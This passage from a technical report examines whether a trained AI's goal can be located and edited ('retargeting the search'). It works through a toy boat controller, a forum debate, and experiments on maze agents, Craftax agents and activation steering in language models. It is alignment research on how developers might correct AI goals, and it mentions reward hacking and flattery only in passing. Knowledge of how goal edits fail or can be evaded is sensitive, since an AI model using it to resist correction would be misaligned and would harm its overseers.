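The assumption about search requires a split, but a weaker one than the split between an estimator and a control law. The world model and the planning can share units, as long as developers can replace the goal where it enters the network and the network recomputes everything that depends on it. The boat's network with a variable target meets this condition, even in the version whose single activation combines position and target. If someone changes the target input from 3 to 8, the boat goes to 8. The effort weight R doesn't meet the condition, because its influence is built into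 the network's weights.

*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) reports on a project to find a place in a small agent where its goal could be edited. It lists three things a person would need to know to make the edit: the desired goal, how the agent encodes that goal, and which component sets the goal of the search.

### Why training might produce such a search

Wentworth defended the assumption about search in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). His main argument is that searches are recursive. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint. A search can call itself on such subproblems only if it accepts different endpoints rather than having a fixed goal.

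An efficient search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that save it from examining every option. If each goal needed its own heuristics, replacing the goal would leave the search with the wrong ones. Wentworth replies that there are general ways to produce heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is useful for solving the real maze. He also argues that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should start by looking for a free slot, whether planning a meeting or a workout.

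Finally, Wentworth expects training to favour compact solutions. If a solution needs fewer weights, the remaining weights can vary freely, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. A single reusable search would be more compact than many specialized ones.

In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness because the usual training penalty favours small weights, not short descriptions. He also thought that recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks, which excludes transformers, the architecture behind most language models. (This objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning and read it back, since that is a kind of loop.) Still, the argument about heuristics made him think internal search was considerably more likely than he had before.

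These arguments concern what training would favour, and there is little direct evidence of a search that someone could retarget to a different goal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a learned planning process in a Sokoban agent, but there are hardly any other goals one could give it in Sokoban.

### Heuristics that contain the old goal

In the discussion of Wentworth's original post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the AI systems people care about would contain a retargetable search, which he considered a very specific claim about how intelligence works. He also preferred methods that still help when interpretability tools are weak. For example, even limited evidence about an opponent's activations could be useful in a debate between two AIs, but retargeting requires understanding the full mechanism.

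Shah's other objection was that a network can't compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 operations. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the computation would go into generating them, and the part of the network that does this may be specific to the old goal. Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to try every plan. For example, A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance, to decide which partial routes to extend. Shah answered that an editor would then have to replace both the goal and the heuristic, and that it was unclear how to find the new heuristic.

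Mark Xu illustrated this with the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with heuristics that are specific to winning. Suppose someone wanted it to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its rules for judging whether a move helps to win would be of no use, and neither would its endgame table, which lists the results of positions with few pieces. (Xu's goal is trivial in ordinary chess, because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, but the same would apply to keeping one's pawns for as long as possible.)

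The boat example shows how much an outdated heuristic can matter. Suppose the controller has a good estimate x̂ of the boat's position and chooses each action u by a small search. For each possible action, it adds the cost of the current step, (x̂ − g)² + 2u², to a stored formula for all later costs, 2·(x̂ + u)². When the target g is 0, this search gives the optimal action, −x̂/2.

An editor finds g and changes it to 10. With a one-step search, the boat stays at 0, because the action can't affect its current distance from the target and the stored formula is still lowest at 0. If the search looks two steps ahead before using the formula, the boat settles at 5. With three steps it settles at 7.5, and each further step halves the remaining gap to 10. If the stored formula is 2·(x̂ + u − g)², the edit works immediately, even with a one-step search.

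Wentworth's reply therefore holds for heuristics that take the goal as an input, like the straight-line distance to a chosen exit. A deeper search can also make up for a heuristic that contains the old goal, but it may require too much computation. In chess, for example, each additional move multiplies the number of positions to examine.

Xu expected specialized methods to be many times faster than general ones, and compared random sorting with quicksort. Shuffling ten items at random until they are in order takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, whereas quicksort needs about 25 comparisons. Wentworth largely accepted that specialized systems would be faster, but replied that they would not be the general AIs that pose most of the risk. Another commenter thought that a retargeted AI could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough if developers retargeted all the relevant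 AIs. Xu answered that a large loss of efficiency would matter even under moderate competition.

Shah and Wentworth came closer to agreement once they specified the design they were discussing. Shah had imagined an AI that is one big search for one fixed goal, and saw no reason why training wouldn't build that goal into its heuristics. Wentworth had in mind a search that the rest of the AI calls with many different subgoals. He wanted to replace only the goal of the outermost call, so the AI could still set subgoals as needed. Shah found this design plausible and had no strong reason to expect retargeting to fail on it, though he still expected real systems to rely more on specialized skills.

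### Editing the boat's controller

A network without any search can also have an editable goal. Take the boat's network with both gains at 1/2, and suppose that someone wants the boat to stay at 10 instead of 0. The optimal action is then −(x̂ − 10)/2, so the obvious edit is to add 5 to the output. The table shows where the boat settles on average after this edit and three others:

| Edit | With action copy (separable) | Without action copy |
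|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the output | 10 | 15 |
| Add 5 to the output and 2.5 to the memory unit | 5 | 10 |
| Add 10/3 to the output | 6.7 | 10 |
| Subtract 10 from every reading | 10 | 10 |

In both networks, adding 5 to the output means that the motor rests when the activation is 10. In the separable network, the activation is a correct estimate of the position, so the boat rests at 10. The network without a copy keeps only a quarter of its activation from one step to the next, because its memory weight is right only for a motor that pushes the boat towards 0. To hold the activation at 10, the readings have to supply the other 7.5 at each step. The input weight is 1/2, so the boat rests at 15. Adding 2.5 to the memory unit at each step corrects for the change in the motor's output, and the boat then rests at 10. The same addition spoils the edit in the separable network, because its estimate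 was already correct.

Now suppose the target stays at 0 and the effort weight rises from 2 to 6. As calculated earlier, changing only the output weight to −1/3 in the network without a copy lowers the cost from 4.33 to 4.03. The memory weight is wrong here too, but the cost is only 0.03 above the optimum of 4.00.

Measured by cost, entanglement can ruin one edit and barely affect another in the same network. With the target at 10, the unedited network's cost is 103 per step. Adding 5 to its output lowers this to 28, but the optimum is 3. The missing correction to the memory unit has the same sign at every step, so its absence shifts the boat's average position. A slightly wrong memory weight affects only the fluctuations around the target, which average out to zero.

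An entangled network can also be easier to edit than to interpret. The two agents described earlier have the same network, but one has a poor sensor and a low penalty on effort, while the other has a good sensor and a high penalty. Adding 2.5 to the output brings the boat to rest at 10 in either case, so an editor can move the target without knowing which agent it is. Setting R to 6 does require knowing, because the agent with the good sensor already has R = 6 and needs no edit, while the other needs a new memory weight of 4/9 and an output weight of −1/3.

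Subtracting 10 from every reading works in both networks because it changes what the estimator receives. The controller still steers to zero, but zero now corresponds to a position of 10. As a side effect, the network no longer estimates the boat's true position. If another part of the controller used the same estimate to avoid a rock at 12, it would avoid position 22 instead.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

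An early attempt to retarget a larger network worked in much the same way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learnt to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so the paper describes the network as having several goals that depend on context.

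About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid corresponding roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely action at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent, so the channels also carried other information that affected behaviour.

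They then set one of the network's 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions on the direct path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. These are per-step averages rather than success rates. On a ten-step path, 0.647 per step gives only about a 1.3 per cent chance of following the direct path without deviating, and 0.695 gives about 2.6 per cent.

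The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found. They also chose the strength of +5.5 by hand, using one maze.

Other edits had asymmetric effects. The researchers calculated how the presence of cheese changed the activations. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away.

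Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". In this report's terms, though, the 11 channels belong more to the estimator than to the goal. They encode the cheese's position, and the edit makes them encode a different position, like the false readings in the boat example. The network's tendency to seek cheese stayed the same. Such an edit would be enough to send the agent to a chosen square, but not to make it avoid cheese or prefer short routes.

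### Later experiments on agents

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tried to change what an agent seeks, and had more success changing its weights than its activations. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and many tasks depend on others. A pickaxe, for example, requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The hope was that such a game would encourage a general ability to plan for different goals.

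Linear probes could predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but probes on the raw observations did about as well. The probes therefore provided no evidence of an explicit goal in the activations beyond what could be guessed from the state of the game. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Copies of the agent then trained for another 50 million steps, each with a new reward, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The original agent earned as much of the new reward as the fully retrained copy after receiving only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of them. Transplanting the weights for two goals at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both.

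This edit requires retraining first, so it doesn't show that anyone could have calculated the new weights from an understanding of the network. The transplanted weights also didn't work as a general goal component that accepts any target. The author interprets the edit as strengthening reflexes for particular goals, such as approaching coal when it is visible. The agent already did the tasks in the normal game, or they were plausibly useful there, so the results don't indicate how to give it a goal for which it has no reflexes.

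*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) changes a network's preference between routes rather than its destination. A small network learns to cross a grid with two routes to the same goal, but is not trained to prefer either. The method then uses one gradient step on the desired behaviour to calculate constants, which it adds to the activations in two layers without changing the weights. Trials on separate validation data determine the strength of the edit. The method needs a measure of the desired behaviour and a place to intervene, but no theory of where the network represents its preferences.

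### Later experiments on language models

A language model usually receives its goal as text, and some of its components seem to return to that text repeatedly. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) identifies attention heads that read the next sub-goal from the task description. In one experiment, the researchers gave these heads information from another task while all other heads kept reading the original. If the model relies on these heads to choose its next operation, it should switch to the other task's next step. The paper reports that such changes can redirect the model's output. It also finds that the next sub-goal can be decoded up to three tokens (words or parts of words) before the model starts on it, so an edit may come too late to affect the current step.

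These heads resemble the replaceable goal that Wentworth's proposal requires, at least for tasks stated in the text. They provide access to the instructions the model is currently following, but not to tendencies that training has built into the weights, such as a habit of flattering users regardless of the instructions.

Other edits change single decisions. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes work in which adding a vector to a model's activations switched its choice from one software tool to another with high accuracy, and the model then filled in the right arguments for the new tool. Each test covered only a single turn. An agent with the same goal could use a different tool once and return to its original plan on the next turn, so these tests don't show that the goal changed.

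A successful edit can also leave the underlying computation unchanged. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares two cases. In the first, training had supervised the intermediate steps of a state-tracking task, and the model had a register that could be edited. When the researchers changed the register's value, the model applied the next operation to the new value. In the second, they used the common steering method of adding an average difference between two sets of activations.

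Steering changed the outputs only with vectors far larger than any natural difference. In a Qwen model, vectors 77 times the size of the median natural change produced 54 per cent of the reference effect, and in a Llama model, vectors 26 times that size produced 82 per cent. At natural strength, steering had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at one layer with a natural one from the target task had less than 2 per cent of the effect of replacing the activations at all the remaining layers. Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit changes the model's computational state only if later steps use the new value as that state. Adding 5 to the output of the boat's network without a copy fails this test, because the memory unit continues as if the target were 0.

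*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between reading activations and editing them. Its agents moved around a grid, and their actions were broadly consistent with the maps that probes decoded from their activations. Yet replacing activations affected the agents' choice of action only when it was done in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the action. Finding the goal's position in one layer and changing it there could therefore have no effect.

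### What remains without a split

Developers who find no separate goal still have several options, which differ in how much they need to know about the network:

| Approach | What one needs to know about the network | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated edit | A place where edits change behaviour, and by how much | Reliable only over the tested range |
| Goal supplied as an input | Which input sets the goal, and which goals training covered | Doesn't remove goals built into the weights |
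| Retraining | Nothing about its internals | Can change the estimator as well |
| Split built in from the start | Its architecture and how it was trained | Too late for a finished network |

A calibrated edit changes the network, measures the effect, and scales the change to get the desired result. Someone could take the boat's network without a copy, add 1 to its output, see that the boat settles at 3, and conclude that reaching 10 takes an addition of 10/3. This works, and once the boat has settled, its cost is the optimal 3 per step. The boat does approach the target more slowly than it would under an optimal controller. Ignoring noise, it is still 2.5 short after three steps, instead of 1.25. Calibration can also improve on the textbook value. For R = 6, the best output weight in this network is about −0.36 instead of −1/3, because it partly compensates for the outdated memory weight.

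Extrapolating beyond the tested range is risky. Suppose that the memory unit's activation can't exceed 9, but nobody has noticed because it never gets that high in normal use. An addition of 10/3 still works, since the activation settles at about 6.7. By extrapolation, an addition of 5 should bring the boat to 15. But the unit can reduce the action by at most 4.5, so the motor pushes the boat outwards by at least 0.5 at every step and the boat never settles.

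One can also keep adjusting an edit while the network is in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists methods of this kind for language models, including one where a feedback controller sets the strength of a steering vector from past measurements. For the boat, such a controller could slowly increase the amount added to the output until the average position was 10, without access to the network's weights. It would need a reliable measurement of the outcome, which is easy to get for a boat's position but not for whether an AI is doing what its user intends.

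If the goal is supplied as an input, developers can change it without finding anything inside the network. In the maze, moving the cheese was more effective than every internal edit. But the network still often went to the top-right corner when the cheese was visible elsewhere, so a goal learned in training can compete with the one in the input. Developers also have to decide before training which goals the input can express. The boat's linear network can accept a target as an input, but not an effort weight.

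Retraining needs a reward or examples that express the new goal, and enough new experience. The Craftax agents needed 50 million steps of retraining, compared with 1 billion steps of original training. If all the weights can change, retraining can correct every part of the network that depends on the goal, even if nobody knows which parts those are. Retraining may also change the estimator, so developers need to test the network's knowledge again afterwards.

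If developers can read a search's goal but can't replace it, interpretability can still help them retrain the network. As one commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out, they could restart training with different settings and check the goal again before deployment. If the goal forms early, they might not have to repeat the whole run.

Training a network to keep its estimator and controller separate, using the methods described earlier, makes later edits predictable. In the boat's separable network, developers can set a new target or effort weight by editing only the output. This separation requires more varied training beforehand and may reduce performance. Developers also have to anticipate what future goals will require. If the estimator tracks only the boat's distance from its course, no edit to the control law can make the boat avoid high waves.
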